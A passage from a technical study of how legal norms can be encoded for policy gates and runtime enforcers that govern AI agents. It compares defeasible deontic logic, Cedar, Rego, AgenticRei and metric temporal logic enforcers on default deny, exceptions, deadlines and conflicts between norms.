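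An operator that ranks permissions is a poor substitute for this. Governatori and colleagues introduce one, ⊙, and encode the remedies in the US Copyright Act as "actual damages ⊙ statutory damages". Their reasoner reaches the second permission only after refuting the first. But the Act lets the owner elect statutory damages instead of actual damages at any time before final judgment. Under the encoding, an owner entitled to actual damages would lose that choice.

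### Two readings of silence

In much private conduct, whatever the law doesn't forbid is allowed. Security engines usually work the other way and block whatever no rule expressly permits, a policy known as default deny. The two readings differ on the list of bugs:

| Proposed act | Ban derived | Express permission derived | Gate that blocks only what is forbidden | Default-deny gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
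| Publish results without approval | yes | no | block | block |
| Publish results with approval | no | yes | allow | allow |
| Send the vendor a list of bugs | no | no | allow | block |

Sending the list breaks no law, but default deny blocks it anyway. The same is true of an act caught in an unresolved conflict between rules. Default deny also changes the result in the manual example. After the company bans quoting vendors' documents, DDL derives neither the ban nor the permission, so a default-deny gate blocks the quotation even though nobody ranked the ban above the permission.

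Some laws already use default deny. Under the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful only on one of the grounds the regulation lists. Where the law doesn't require default deny, it is a safety margin that a company adds. It makes sense for an agent that can call hundreds of tools, because if developers forget to write a rule, the agent refuses to act rather than breaking the law.

Default deny can also cause a breach. If an employee publishes the results without approval, the agent must remove them. Where a duty doesn't count as a permission, as in the 2012 logic, someone has to write a separate permission for the removal, or the gate will block it. The same is true of an engine that supports only "permit" and "forbid".

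A refusal should therefore include the reason, because the agent needs to find another way if, for example, Article 2 forbids the action, whereas a rule may be missing if none permits it. AgenticRei distinguishes the two cases by returning either PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY.

### How Cedar and Rego decide

Cedar is a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which also uses it to control agents in its Bedrock AgentCore service. A Cedar request names a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context. Each policy is a `permit` or a `forbid`, with optional `when` and `unless` conditions. As Cedar's documentation describes it, the engine evaluates every policy and then decides:

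1. If any `forbid` is satisfied, deny.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` is satisfied, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The order of the policies does not affect the decision. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove this, as well as default deny and the rule that `forbid` overrides `permit`. The answer also lists the policies that determined the decision, and this list is empty when rule 3 applies.

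Cedar's weak point is its handling of errors. It skips any policy that causes one, for example by referring to an attribute that the resource lacks. Cedar's designers chose this so that adding one faulty policy can't block every request. But if the skipped policy is a `forbid`, a broad `permit` can let through a call that the `forbid` would have blocked. Cedar reports the error with its decision, so a legal gate can and should block the call whenever a `forbid` has failed.

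Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. A Rego rule defines a value, and if no rule applies the value is undefined. The line `default allow := false` turns an undefined answer into a refusal, which Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends where a policy needs default deny. That line doesn't settle how the policy treats silence, however. In an introductory example, Open Policy Agent follows it with a rule that allows a configuration if there are zero violations:

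```
default allow := false

allow if count(violation) == 0
```

This policy allows any action that breaks no listed rule. For full default deny, `allow` must also require an express permission.

Missing data has the same effect in Open Policy Agent as in Cedar. If a violation rule refers to an absent field, the rule is undefined and the policy reports no violation. Built-in functions that fail also return "undefined" unless the caller turns on strict errors, according to the *Policy Language* documentation.

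Much like Catala, OPA reports a conflict when two Rego rules give the same variable different values. An `else` chain can avoid the conflict by ordering the rules, but the documentation advises using it sparingly because it makes the rules depend closely on each other.

### A payment under AgenticRei

AgenticRei uses an older policy language called Rei. Its policies contain permissions, prohibitions and three constructs that Cedar and Rego don't have as such:

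- A provision attaches a duty to a permission.
- A dispensation releases the agent from a duty.
- A rule priority states that one named rule prevails over another.

The payment example from Joshi and colleagues combines all of these. An agent must not execute a high-value payment by itself. Approval from a named treasury authority permits the payment, and this permission outranks the ban. The permission comes with a duty to file a Currency Transaction Report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, within 15 days. If the other party is an exempt person under the regulations, a dispensation outranks this duty and waives the report.

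A high-value payment without approval is therefore blocked. With approval it goes ahead, and the agent must file the report unless the other party is exempt.

The encoding doesn't match its description for smaller payments. The policy's only permission requires treasury approval regardless of the amount, so the policy blocks even a $5 payment that lacks approval. If the treasury approves the $5 payment, the policy also requires a report, although Joshi and colleagues intend that duty only for payments above the reporting threshold. The ban on high-value payments never changes a verdict in this policy on its own, since default deny would block them anyway. The ban can change verdicts once another rule permits ordinary payments.

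DDL can express the same norms with the rules it already has, and a dispensation becomes a permission not to act:

```
h: high_value             ⇒O ¬pay
a: approval               ⇒P pay
f: pay, above_threshold   ⇒O file
e: exempt                 ⇒P ¬file

a > h     e > f
```

Rule f now includes the missing threshold. A default-deny gate would also need a rule that permits ordinary payments.

### The export exception as an "unless" condition

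Joshi and colleagues claim that a flat engine, which has a plain list of allow and deny rules, can't express most of their policies. Their main example is an organisation that prohibits the export of regulated datasets, except by an agent with a credential from the compliance authority. They say a flat engine can't handle this policy because a stated priority resolves the conflict between the prohibition and the exception, and because the policy itself specifies which issuer is trusted.

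In Cedar, the exception can be written like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.regulated }
unless { context.issuers.contains("compliance-authority") };

permit (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.regulated &&
       context.issuers.contains("compliance-authority") };
```

The `permit` is necessary because an `unless` on a `forbid` only lifts the ban, like a defeater. With complete data, these two policies give the same verdicts as AgenticRei's. Only an agent with the right credential may export a regulated dataset. Neither engine allows the export of an unregulated dataset, because no rule permits it. The trusted issuer appears in the policy text. Other software has to verify the credential first. AgenticRei also does this before the request reaches its engine, though the prototype only simulates the verification.

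The method works for any set of rules whose conditions are plain facts. DDL permits an act if some permission applies and every applicable ban is outranked by an applicable permission. Cedar allows an act if some `permit` is satisfied and no `forbid` is. If a programmer copies the conditions of all the permissions that outrank a ban into that ban's `unless` clause, and does this for every ban, the two tests give the same result. This includes cases of team defeat, such as when a company waiver lifts one ban and a customer's consent lifts another.

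The claim is therefore wrong about verdicts on this kind of rule, but it is right that neither Cedar nor Rego has a ranking that someone can name, audit or place under a higher authority's control. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service built on Cedar that takes an evaluation priority from its configuration, so the ranking is outside the policies.

The Cedar version also fails less safely. If the request has no `issuers` field, both policies cause an error and Cedar skips them. Default deny then blocks the export, unless another policy permits project members to export datasets. In that case, Cedar allows the export of regulated data without any credential. To prevent this, the software that builds the request must always supply the list, even when it is empty. AgenticRei's ban doesn't mention the credential, so it stays in force when the credential is missing.

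### What the rewriting costs

Suppose the organisation decides to allow exports under a subpoena as well. In AgenticRei, it adds a permission and a priority and leaves the ban unchanged. In Cedar, it adds a `permit` and also edits the ban, which may belong to a different department.

If a subpoena overrides five bans, AgenticRei needs five priorities and Cedar needs five edited `unless` clauses, so neither saves much work at first. Changing the exception later is easier in AgenticRei. If a subpoena now counts only after the legal department has reviewed it, a policy writer changes one permission in AgenticRei but has to change the `permit` and all five bans in Cedar, where any ban the writer misses keeps the old exception. Rego avoids most of this repeated editing because one rule can define "valid subpoena" and the others can refer to it by name.

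Cedar keeps exceptions inside the ban and lets no `permit` override a `forbid`, so that a reader can understand a ban without looking at the permissions that exist now or might be added later. With ranked rules, a new permission and a new priority can create an exception to a ban whose text hasn't changed. Cedar's arrangement is safer for a ban that must never be overridden, but ranked rules are easier to maintain when the law has many exceptions from several sources.

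Permissions that depend on other permissions are harder to rewrite. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that policies don't refer to or depend on one another. Article 3's condition, "permitted to publish the results", therefore has to be replaced with "has approval or a commission", copied from Articles 2 and 4. If the parties later add a third ground for publication, somebody must remember to update the rule on comments too. In Rego, that rule can use the conclusion about publication directly if the programmer gives the conclusion a separate name.

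One Cedar policy can apply a ban to a whole tree of record types, because Cedar's `in` operator matches everything below a given entity in a hierarchy. Joshi and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that a Cedar author must list each concrete type of protected health information or maintain a separate list. With Cedar, the application has to supply the tree, whereas AgenticRei's reasoner can work out membership from an ontology's class definitions. In both systems, the ban does not cover a record type that nobody has classified.

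Duties attached to permissions can be rewritten too, at least as output. OPA can return any structured data, so a Rego policy can return the payment duty along with its verdict:

```
default allow := false

allow if "treasury-authority" in input.issuers

duties contains "file report within 15 days" if {
  allow
  input.amount > data.reporting_threshold
  not input.counterparty_exempt
}
```

The duty arises because the payment is allowed, and the last condition implements the dispensation. If the input omits the exemption, the duty still applies, which is the safe result, but if it omits the amount, the duty silently disappears.

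Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny" with its diagnostics, so the duty would have to go into an annotation on a `permit`. Cedar stores annotations but does not use them when deciding. The surrounding software can look up the policies that allowed the payment and read the duties from their annotations. A dispensation becomes an `unless` condition on the `permit` that carries the duty.

Both engines treat such a duty as plain data. They don't detect that "file the report" conflicts with a ban on filing it unless a programmer writes a test for that pair. After returning a duty, they don't track whether it is fulfilled. AgenticRei registers the duty with a deadline, but in a component outside its logic engine, and a company could put a similar component behind Cedar or Rego.

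## Deadlines and duties that outlast the action

Once a gate has allowed a call, the law may still require something of the agent. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a compliance officer who reads a regulated dataset must log the access within 60 seconds. An earlier version of the evaluation licence gave the licensee 24 hours to remove unapproved results. A duty of confidentiality may bind an agent for as long as it holds the data. Checking the call alone can't establish that the agent has met any of these duties, because each depends on what happens afterwards.

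### When a duty is fulfilled and when it is breached

Governatori and Rotolo add time to their logic of violations in a paper in Journal of Applied Logics' *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019). They give each obligation a period in which it is in force, and distinguish three types:

- A punctual obligation applies at a single instant. A bank that makes a wire transfer must at the same time send the receiving bank a message over SWIFT, the interbank network.
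- An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once during the period. A customer must pay within seven days of receiving an invoice.
- A maintenance obligation requires a condition to hold at every instant of the period. A customer who opens a bank account must keep a positive balance for 30 days.

The type of duty determines when a check can give a final result. The customer fulfils the duty to pay by paying, and breaches it only if the seventh day ends without payment. A single overdraft immediately breaches the duty to keep a positive balance, but that duty is fulfilled only when the 30 days end without one. A confidentiality duty with no end date can therefore be breached but never finally fulfilled. If an achievement duty has no deadline, a log can show that it was fulfilled but never that it was breached. When a statute only requires notice "promptly", someone therefore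 has to choose a number of hours before a program can detect late notice.

The period when a norm applies can start or end with an event as well as on a date. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* contrasts a parking ban between 10am and 5pm with one that runs from the start of rain until 15 minutes after it stops. A clock is enough to check the first ban, but checking the second also requires weather reports.

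An agent may also do the required act early. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) treats it as a problem that an act done before a deadline norm becomes active can satisfy the norm. The encoding has to state, for each duty, whether an earlier act counts. Payment in advance should count, since the customer then owes nothing when the invoice arrives. A log entry written an hour before the agent reads a dataset should not, because it doesn't record that reading.

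Some duties persist after their deadline. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, a customer must pay by tomorrow or else pay a fine within three days of missing that deadline. Governatori and Rotolo count the customer as compliant if he pays both the original sum and the fine on the day after tomorrow, so the duty to pay the original sum must have survived its deadline. By contrast, a duty to warn users before a server restarts lapses at the restart, because a warning no longer helps anyone. A program that tracks duties should keep an overdue payment on its list, but record a missed warning as a breach and close it.

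### The 24-hour removal rule on a timeline

Suppose two agents each publish their results without approval, and one of them is slow to remove the material:

```
Hour      0               6                 24              30
          |---------------|-----------------|---------------|
Agent A   publishes       removes
          ban breached    breach repaired

Agent B   publishes                         deadline        removes
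          ban breached                      duty breached   too late to repair
```

Both agents breach the ban on publishing at hour 0, and the duty to remove the material takes effect at the same moment. Agent A compensates for its breach by removing the material at hour 6. Until then it has breached the ban but not the duty to remove, so a check needs a status for "violated, repair still possible". Agent B commits a second breach at hour 24 because it has not removed the material by then, and its removal at hour 30 is too late to count as compensation.

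The timeless encoding from Robaldo and colleagues can't distinguish these cases. The 24-hour limit alone doesn't settle whether Agent B must still remove the results after hour 24. The encoding should let the duty persist, because the results are still online and the vendor still has the same interest in their removal.

### Governatori's objection to temporal logic

Temporal logic, which engineers use to verify hardware and software, seems suited to deadlines. Linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates formulas on a run, a sequence of states. G p means p holds now and in every later state, and F p means p holds now or in some later state. Some researchers on business processes and multi-agent systems write norms as LTL formulas and call a process compliant if its runs satisfy them.

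Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that this method can misrepresent the law. His example is a fictional privacy act based on Australian legislation:

- Section 1 forbids the collection of personal information without a court order.
- Section 2 makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected personal information before accessing it.
- Section 3 forbids the collection of medical information by anyone who is not permitted to collect personal information.

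An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but does not permit it, so Section 3 still forbids the organisation to collect the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

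To encode the act, he writes a prohibition of p as G ¬p. If permission is only the absence of a prohibition, as in SDL, "permitted" becomes ¬G ¬p, which is equivalent to F p. He also defines a temporal version of the compensation operator ⊗. Here ¬p ⊗ q is true if p never happens, or if p happens at some point and q happens then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
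- N2: order → F personal
- N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical
- N4: F personal → F medical

The organisation's run has no court order in any state. It collects both kinds of information in the first state and destroys the personal information in the second. This run satisfies every formula:

| Formula | Why it is true of the run |
|---|---|
| N1 | The organisation breaches the ban on collecting personal information, then compensates by destroying it |
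| N2 | There is no court order, so the conditional is true |
| N3 | The organisation does collect personal information, so the condition "never collects it" is false |
| N4 | The organisation collects both kinds of information |

By this test the organisation is compliant, although it collected the medical information illegally. The error is in N3. The act bars anyone who *may not* collect personal information from collecting medical information, but N3 bars only those who *do not* collect personal information. The organisation therefore avoids the Section 3 prohibition by collecting personal information in breach of Section 1.

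N2 also gives the wrong result. It is false when an organisation obtains a court order and never uses it, so a checker would report an unused permission as a violation.

### The reply, and what survives of the objection

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen", and nothing in LTL forces anyone to write it that way. They classify the runs directly:

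- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

(The first formula is slightly shortened.) Every run falls into exactly one of these classes. Governatori's run is violating because it contains a state with medical collection and no court order.

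Governatori conceded in his conclusion that the paradox affects one formalisation, not linear temporal logic itself. He wrote that one could list all the lawful runs of a system and derive formulas from them, but that this would be useless. People would already have done the legal reasoning, and a system tested against formulas taken from its own runs would always pass.

That criticism doesn't apply to the formulas in the reply. They come from the conditions in the act and can reject a run that nobody has considered, as a runtime check must. So temporal logic can describe compliance with this act, including compliance through repair.

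His point about permission still holds, because the three formulas contain no permission. Section 3 depends on whether the organisation is permitted to collect personal information, and Alechina and colleagues replaced that condition with "there is a court order". If the legislature adds consent as a second ground for collecting personal information, someone has to work out that the change also affects medical information and edit all three formulas. The same problem arose when Article 3 of the licence had to be rewritten for Cedar.

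It therefore makes sense to use a reasoner with exceptions and permissions to work out which duties apply, and temporal formulas to check whether the agent has met them. *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (Degelo, 2025) describes a language that connects these steps. A programmer writes constitutive rules, regulative rules and exceptions in Lex, and the compiler translates them into temporal logic, so nobody has to merge the exceptions into the formulas by hand.

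The formulas in the reply also lack a deadline. If an organisation has collected personal information and not yet destroyed it, F destroy could still come true, so no finite log can prove a breach. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit. They would also prefer to replace "destroy" with a condition on the whole run, that nobody reads the data until the organisation destroys them. The defence would then fail as soon as anyone reads the data, which a check can detect.

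### Suppressing, causing and observing events

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express time limits, and it has variables for people and data and operators that refer to the past. David Basin, François Hublet, Srđan Krstić and their colleagues at ETH Zurich have built enforcers that keep a running system compliant with MFOTL policies. The system reports its events to the enforcer, which keeps a timestamped log and sends commands back.

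Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, explain that an enforcer's power depends on how engineers connect it to the system:

- It can suppress an event if the system asks before acting. A system can ask permission before each use of personal data, for example.
- It can cause an event if the system provides a way to trigger it, such as an interface for erasing a record from the database.
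- It can only observe the rest. A customer's consent is an example, since software can neither prevent it nor produce it.

A basic privacy policy then looks like this, in a notation close to theirs:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a, d, u, p.
  use(a, d, u, p) IMPLIES ONCE consent(u, a, p)
```

The policy requires that a user has consented, at some earlier time, to each purpose for which an application uses their data. The enforcer suppresses any use without such consent. But if a user consents in January and withdraws consent in March, the policy still allows the use in April. Degelo's policy for marketing emails avoids this by also requiring that the user has not revoked consent since giving it.

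A policy is enforceable if some enforcer can keep every possible run compliant, whatever the system and its users do. For a policy of the form "whenever A happens, B happens", the enforcer must be able to suppress A or cause B. No algorithm can decide enforceability for every MFOTL formula, so the tools accept formulas whose structure guarantees enforceability. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) proves that, within a large class of policies, every enforceable one has an equivalent in this restricted form.

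The licence shows what this means for a duty that follows a breach. Suppose the enforcer can block the agent from publishing but can only observe an employee who publishes by hand. Leaving commissions aside, the removal rule is:

```
ALWAYS FORALL r.
  (publish(r) AND NOT ONCE approve(r))
    IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 24h] remove(r)
```

If the results are on the company's own website and the enforcer can take them down, the enforcer can guarantee this rule even after the employee's breach, but it can't guarantee that the employee obeys the ban on publishing. If a programmer added that ban to the enforced policy, one unapproved publication would make the whole policy false, and no later command could make it true again. The ban on publishing by employees therefore belongs in a separate monitor that reports violations, and the enforced policy should contain only the ban on publishing by the agent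 and the duty to remove.

EVENTUALLY covers only the time from each publication onward, so an earlier removal can't excuse a later publication, as it wrongly could in the plain ASP version of the licence.

### Acting when nobody makes a call

A gate that runs only when the agent makes a call will miss a deadline that passes in silence. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, therefore developed an enforcer that can also act on its own initiative. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, extend it in a 2025 tool called EnfGuard. For the removal rule, their method works as follows:

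1. The system reports an unapproved publication. The enforcer stores a pending duty to remove those results, with 24 hours left.
2. At each tick of the clock, the enforcer reduces the time left.
3. If the system reports a removal, the enforcer deletes the pending duty.
4. If no removal has occurred when the time left reaches zero, the enforcer causes one.

Stored duties of this kind need a finite limit, so "within 24 hours" is enforceable by causing the act and "eventually" is not.

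The enforcer waits until the last moment because it is designed to be transparent, meaning it intervenes only when the policy would otherwise be violated. The agent or the employee can therefore remove the material first. Waiting this long is risky, because a failed command at hour 24 leaves no time for a second attempt. A company can reduce the risk by giving the enforcer a shorter limit than the licence does, say 20 hours.

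### A GDPR duty that blocking can guarantee

Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, a controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. An enforcer can ensure compliance with this duty by suppressing the processing whenever evidence of consent is missing, even though it cannot create that evidence.

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić translated 966 formulas from DAPRECO, the library of GDPR rules mentioned earlier, into MFOTL. The formula for Article 7(1) imposed the duty only if the person consented at the moment of processing. People normally consent beforehand, so the encoded duty would hardly ever arise. Legal experts had reviewed the DAPRECO version of this article. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed the error because nobody had documented what the predicates meant and because the original logic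 represents time in a complicated way. They found many similar faults in the library's encodings of seven GDPR articles, although no lawyer took part in their study.

Their correction puts ONCE in front of the consent. A checking tool then confirmed that an enforcer can guarantee the formula by blocking processing.

The corrected formula still has a gap, because it imposes the duty only if the log contains the consent on which the controller relies. If the controller claims consent that nobody gave, the condition is false and this rule does not block the processing, even though the controller could not demonstrate consent. A separate rule on lawful processing would have to block it. It would be safer to impose the duty whenever the controller relies on consent, whether or not the log contains it.

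### How fast the enforcers run

Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on 39 policies with recorded and synthetic logs, using an ordinary desktop processor. They replayed the logs faster and faster until the tool could no longer keep up. The rates below are the highest at which it kept up.

| Test | Events per second | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six GDPR policies, one year of a job application system | 810 to 3,238 | 3 ms |
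| Eleven data-use policies, one day of a Nokia data collection system | about 3,000 to 14,000 | 29 ms |
| Six fraud detection policies that add up or count events | 20 to 640 | 392 ms |

One policy, for a distributed computing platform, was too slow to enforce in real time. On the largest GDPR policy, EnfGuard handled 810 events per second, compared with 25 for its predecessor, WhyEnf, which could express only 17 of the 39 policies.

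An agent that makes a few calls per second is well within these limits. But the figures cover only the time the enforcer needs to decide. A system may take much longer to carry out a command such as erasing a customer's data from every database.

### Issuing a duty and verifying its discharge

AgenticRei gives the agent its duties as text, but a language model may omit a duty, misinterpret it or stop running before carrying it out. The component that records the deadlines therefore escalates any duty still open when its deadline passes.

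That component needs evidence that each duty has been discharged. The agent's statement "I have notified the security officer" is no better as evidence than its claim that a user approved a transfer. The mail server's record of the notification is better, and a reply from the officer is better still. The list of open duties must also persist after the agent's session ends, since a report may be due two weeks after the agent has finished its task.

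The surrounding software can carry out some duties itself, without instructing the agent. When the gate allows an agent to read a regulated dataset, the software can write the log entry well within the 60 seconds. A report to a regulator is harder because somebody may have to describe the transaction in words. In that case, the software can check for the regulator's acknowledgement and, if none has arrived, alert a person several days before the deadline, since an alert at the deadline would be too late to prevent the breach.

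### What can be guaranteed

Whether software can guarantee a duty depends on which events it controls:

| Duty | What the software controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must not publish without approval | It can suppress the agent's call | Guaranteed before the act |
| The controller must be able to demonstrate consent | It can suppress the processing | Guaranteed before the act |
| The agent must keep data confidential | It can suppress the agent's disclosures, but not an employee's | Guaranteed for the agent, monitored for the employee |
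| Someone must log each access within 60 seconds | It can write the log entry | Guaranteed by the deadline |
| Someone must remove results from the company's website within 24 hours | It can take the page down | Guaranteed by the deadline |
| Someone must remove results from another company's website within 24 hours | It can only look at the page | Monitored |

These guarantees hold only if the system reports every relevant event and carries out every command. If an agent can send data through a channel that the enforcer doesn't monitor, even the duty of confidentiality is no longer guaranteed.

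A company can sometimes guarantee that a duty will be met, rather than only monitor it, by delaying the action that triggers it. For example, the software could block an agent from releasing a large payment until somebody has prepared the required report and the software is ready to file it. This is stricter than the law, which allows the report up to 15 days after the payment, so it delays lawful payments. It is also impossible when someone else's action triggers the duty. If a customer asks a company to erase her data, the software can't prevent the request, so it must be able to erase the data or alert someone who can.

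## Conflicting norms within and between legal systems

One law may require a company to erase a customer's data at her request while another requires the company to keep it. No software can fulfil both duties, so somebody has to decide which norm prevails before an enforcer acts.

### Authority, specificity and date

Lawyers have three standard criteria for conflicts of this kind, usually known by their Latin names:

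- *Lex superior*: the norm from the higher source prevails, so a statute defeats a regulation made under it.
- *Lex specialis*: the more specific norm prevails over the more general one.
- *Lex posterior*: the later norm prevails over the earlier one.

Rotolo and Sartor (2024), in *Logical Models for Private International Law*, note that a superiority relation can represent all of them. For DDL, another program has to generate the pairs from what it knows about each rule. For two conflicting rules r and s, it could add r > s in these cases:

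- Authority: the source of r ranks above the source of s.
- Specificity: the conditions of r include all the conditions of s and at least one more.
- Date: the legislature enacted r after s.

These criteria can disagree. Suppose a statute of 2010 requires brokers to keep recordings of customer calls, and a statute of 2020 forbids all companies to keep them:

```
a: recording, broker ⇒O keep      (2010)
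b: recording         ⇒O ¬keep     (2020)
```

Specificity gives a > b, and date gives b > a. If the program adds both pairs, each rule defeats the other, and DDL's proof conditions hold for both duties. The reasoner then derives both that the broker must keep the recordings and that the broker must not keep them. Adding neither pair would at least avoid the contradiction.

The criteria therefore need a ranking. Lawyers usually put authority first, and their maxim that a later general law does not displace an earlier special one puts specificity above date. Under this ranking, the broker must keep the recordings. If the 2010 rule were only a regulation, the 2020 statute would prevail despite being more general. But the maxim is only a presumption. The 2020 legislature may have wanted to end the special treatment of brokers, and a program can't find that out by comparing dates and conditions.

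Even with a fixed order, the generated ranking can go wrong. Take a broker's recording of a call about a complaint that is still open, and four statutes of equal authority:

| Rule | Year | Conditions | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2010 | recording, broker | keep |
| b | 2020 | recording | do not keep |
| c | 2012 | complaint, still open | keep |
| d | 2021 | complaint | do not keep |

Specificity gives a > b and c > d. It can't rank b against c, or d against a, because neither rule's conditions include the other's. Ranking those pairs by date gives b > c and d > a, which makes the priorities circular. Because DDL allows team defeat, a and c together defeat both bans, while b and d together defeat both duties to keep the recording, so the reasoner again proves contradictory duties. Software can find such circles before deployment, but a person with legal knowledge has to decide which priority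 to remove.

A ranking is also unsuitable when a court has declared the lower norm invalid. That norm should no longer apply at all, but under a ranking it would still apply wherever the higher norm doesn't.

### The priority missing from the licence

These criteria hardly help with the evaluation licence. Articles 2 and 4 belong to the same contract, so neither authority nor date ranks them. Ranking them by specificity depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. In the DDL version, the ban (2a) has the condition "evaluate" and the duty to publish (4a) has "commission" and "evaluate", so a program that compares conditions would rank 4a higher. But neither rule is more specific in the list of norms from Robaldo and colleagues, where 4a has only the commission as its condition, or if the programmer keeps the words "without approval" inside the ban. Because the ranking changes with such choices,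 it is poor evidence of what the parties agreed.

Robaldo and colleagues added the priority themselves, and they accept that someone could argue the contract leaves it unspecified. The contract also doesn't specify who commissions the evaluation. If the vendor does, the commission arguably includes its approval, but if a magazine does, the vendor hasn't approved anything.

Suppose we remove 4a > 2a. The agent has a licence, an evaluation and a commission, but no approval.

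1. Rules 2a and 4a both apply. The reasoner discards 2b because there is no approval.
2. Neither rule outranks the other, so the reasoner refutes both O(publish) and O(¬publish).
3. Publishing and not publishing are therefore both weakly permitted.
4. No rule establishes P(publish), so the reasoner discards 3b, and 3a gives O(¬comment).

The agent may publish its results or withhold them, but it may not comment on them. If it publishes, it has no duty to remove the material.

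Publishing gets the same tags here as sending the vendor a list of bugs, an action no norm mentions. The conclusions alone therefore don't distinguish a conflict from an absence of norms, and DDL gives no warning like Catala's conflict error. A gate can detect the conflict by also checking the rules. The conflict is unresolved if the reasoner has refuted both the duty and the ban, and a prescriptive rule applied on each side.

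### Whether a conflict creates permissions

Governatori and Mullins ask what a reasoner should conclude about permission when two norms conflict directly and nothing ranks them. Other norms may depend on the answer, as the permission to comment depends on the permission to publish. They consider three options: both acts are permitted, neither is, or the logic leaves a gap.

They reject "neither" because every available action would then be illegal. They assume that a legal system is consistent overall, since real systems have principles for resolving conflicts. They reject the gap because a judge generally can't refuse to decide whether a dependent norm applies.

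That leaves both acts permitted. They argue that a duty to do something makes no sense unless doing it is permitted, so each norm expressly derogates from the other. On this view, Article 4 would expressly permit the commissioned agent to publish, so rule 3b would apply and the agent could also comment. The derivation above gives the opposite result on comments because that form of DDL derives a permission from a duty only after proving the duty.

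Their argument suits a judge better than a gate, because an agent's choice doesn't settle the matter between the parties as a judge's ruling does. If the legal system always has some principle that resolves the conflict, then one of the two norms prevails and one of the two acts is unlawful, even if the reasoner can't determine which. Treating both acts as permitted lets the reasoner continue the derivation, but the agent's company would have no defence if a court later held that Article 2 prevailed.

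The result also depends on the vocabulary used to encode the case. In the shipping case with two contracts and one remaining ship, Governatori and Mullins hold that both obligations stand, because "perform contract 1" and "perform contract 2" conflict only because of a further fact about the ship. A programmer could instead encode the same case as a duty to use the ship for contract 1 and a duty not to do so. The conflict would then be direct, the reasoner would derive neither duty, and the claim for damages would disappear.

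The licence's duty of silence could be cancelled in the same way if the commission came from a magazine under a separate contract. The company would have promised the magazine that it would publish and the vendor that it would not, and a court might well hold it to both promises. Labelling each duty with the party it is owed to is safer, because a duty to one party then doesn't cancel a duty to another.

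### Four responses to an unresolved conflict

A gate that detects the conflict can block the act, refer it to a human, pick the course with the smallest weighted violation, or let the agent take either course.

Blocking publication is itself a breach if Article 4 prevails. But Article 4 sets no deadline, so a delay does little harm, whereas publication is hard to undo once readers have copied the results. If Article 4 gave the agent a week, the block would risk a breach when the week ended. When one norm forbids something irreversible, blocking makes sense only for as long as the opposing duty can be postponed.

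Referring the conflict to a human makes use of that time. The human may not have to rank the norms, because the vendor's approval could remove the conflict. If the vendor approves, 2b defeats the ban and the agent may publish. If the vendor refuses, someone with the authority to interpret the contract has to choose which norm prevails. That choice should then go into the rule set as a priority, with a name, a date and a reason, so the next agent in this position gets a verdict without a referral.

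Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and choose the act whose broken norms have the lowest total weight. In their example, a self-driving car must move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) and must not move right if there is a cyclist on that side (weight 2). If there is a cyclist, the car stays, because staying breaks the norm with the lower weight. If the car can't detect whether there is a cyclist, the choice is based on the worst case and the car stays, even if the space is empty and moving would have broken no norm.

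This method suits a car because a person would not have time to resolve a conflict that the car referred to them. In the licence case, giving the ban a weight of 2 and the duty to publish a weight of 3 has the same effect as the missing priority, so the duty prevails and the agent publishes. Swapping the weights prevents the agent from publishing.

Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest representing *lex specialis* by giving the more specific norm a higher weight. Weights differ from a superiority relation in two ways that matter to a lawyer. First, they add up, so a norm with a weight of 3 prevails over one with a weight of 2 but loses to two such norms together. To prevent this, each weight must exceed the sum of all the lower ones, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Second, the agent still incurs the penalty for the norm that lost. A broker that lawfully kept its recordings under the 2010 statute would still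 be recorded as violating the 2020 statute. In DDL the outranked ban is not in force, so the broker has not violated it.

Letting the agent do either follows from the two weak permissions and from Governatori and Mullins's view. This is fine for trivial conflicts, such as one company guideline requiring reports in PDF and another forbidding it. For serious conflicts, it leaves a legal question to the language model, and two agents in the same company may answer it differently.

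For most legal gates, the best default seems to be to block the act and refer it with a time limit. Weights are a fallback for agents that must act before anyone can reply.

### Questions that arise across borders

Authority and date are of little use when the two norms come from different countries. A French statute isn't higher than an American one, and nobody would say that it repeals an earlier American law. Legal systems handle such cases by separating three questions:

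- Competence: which authority may decide the case?
- Applicable law: whose rules does that authority apply?
- Recognition: what effect does its decision have in another country?

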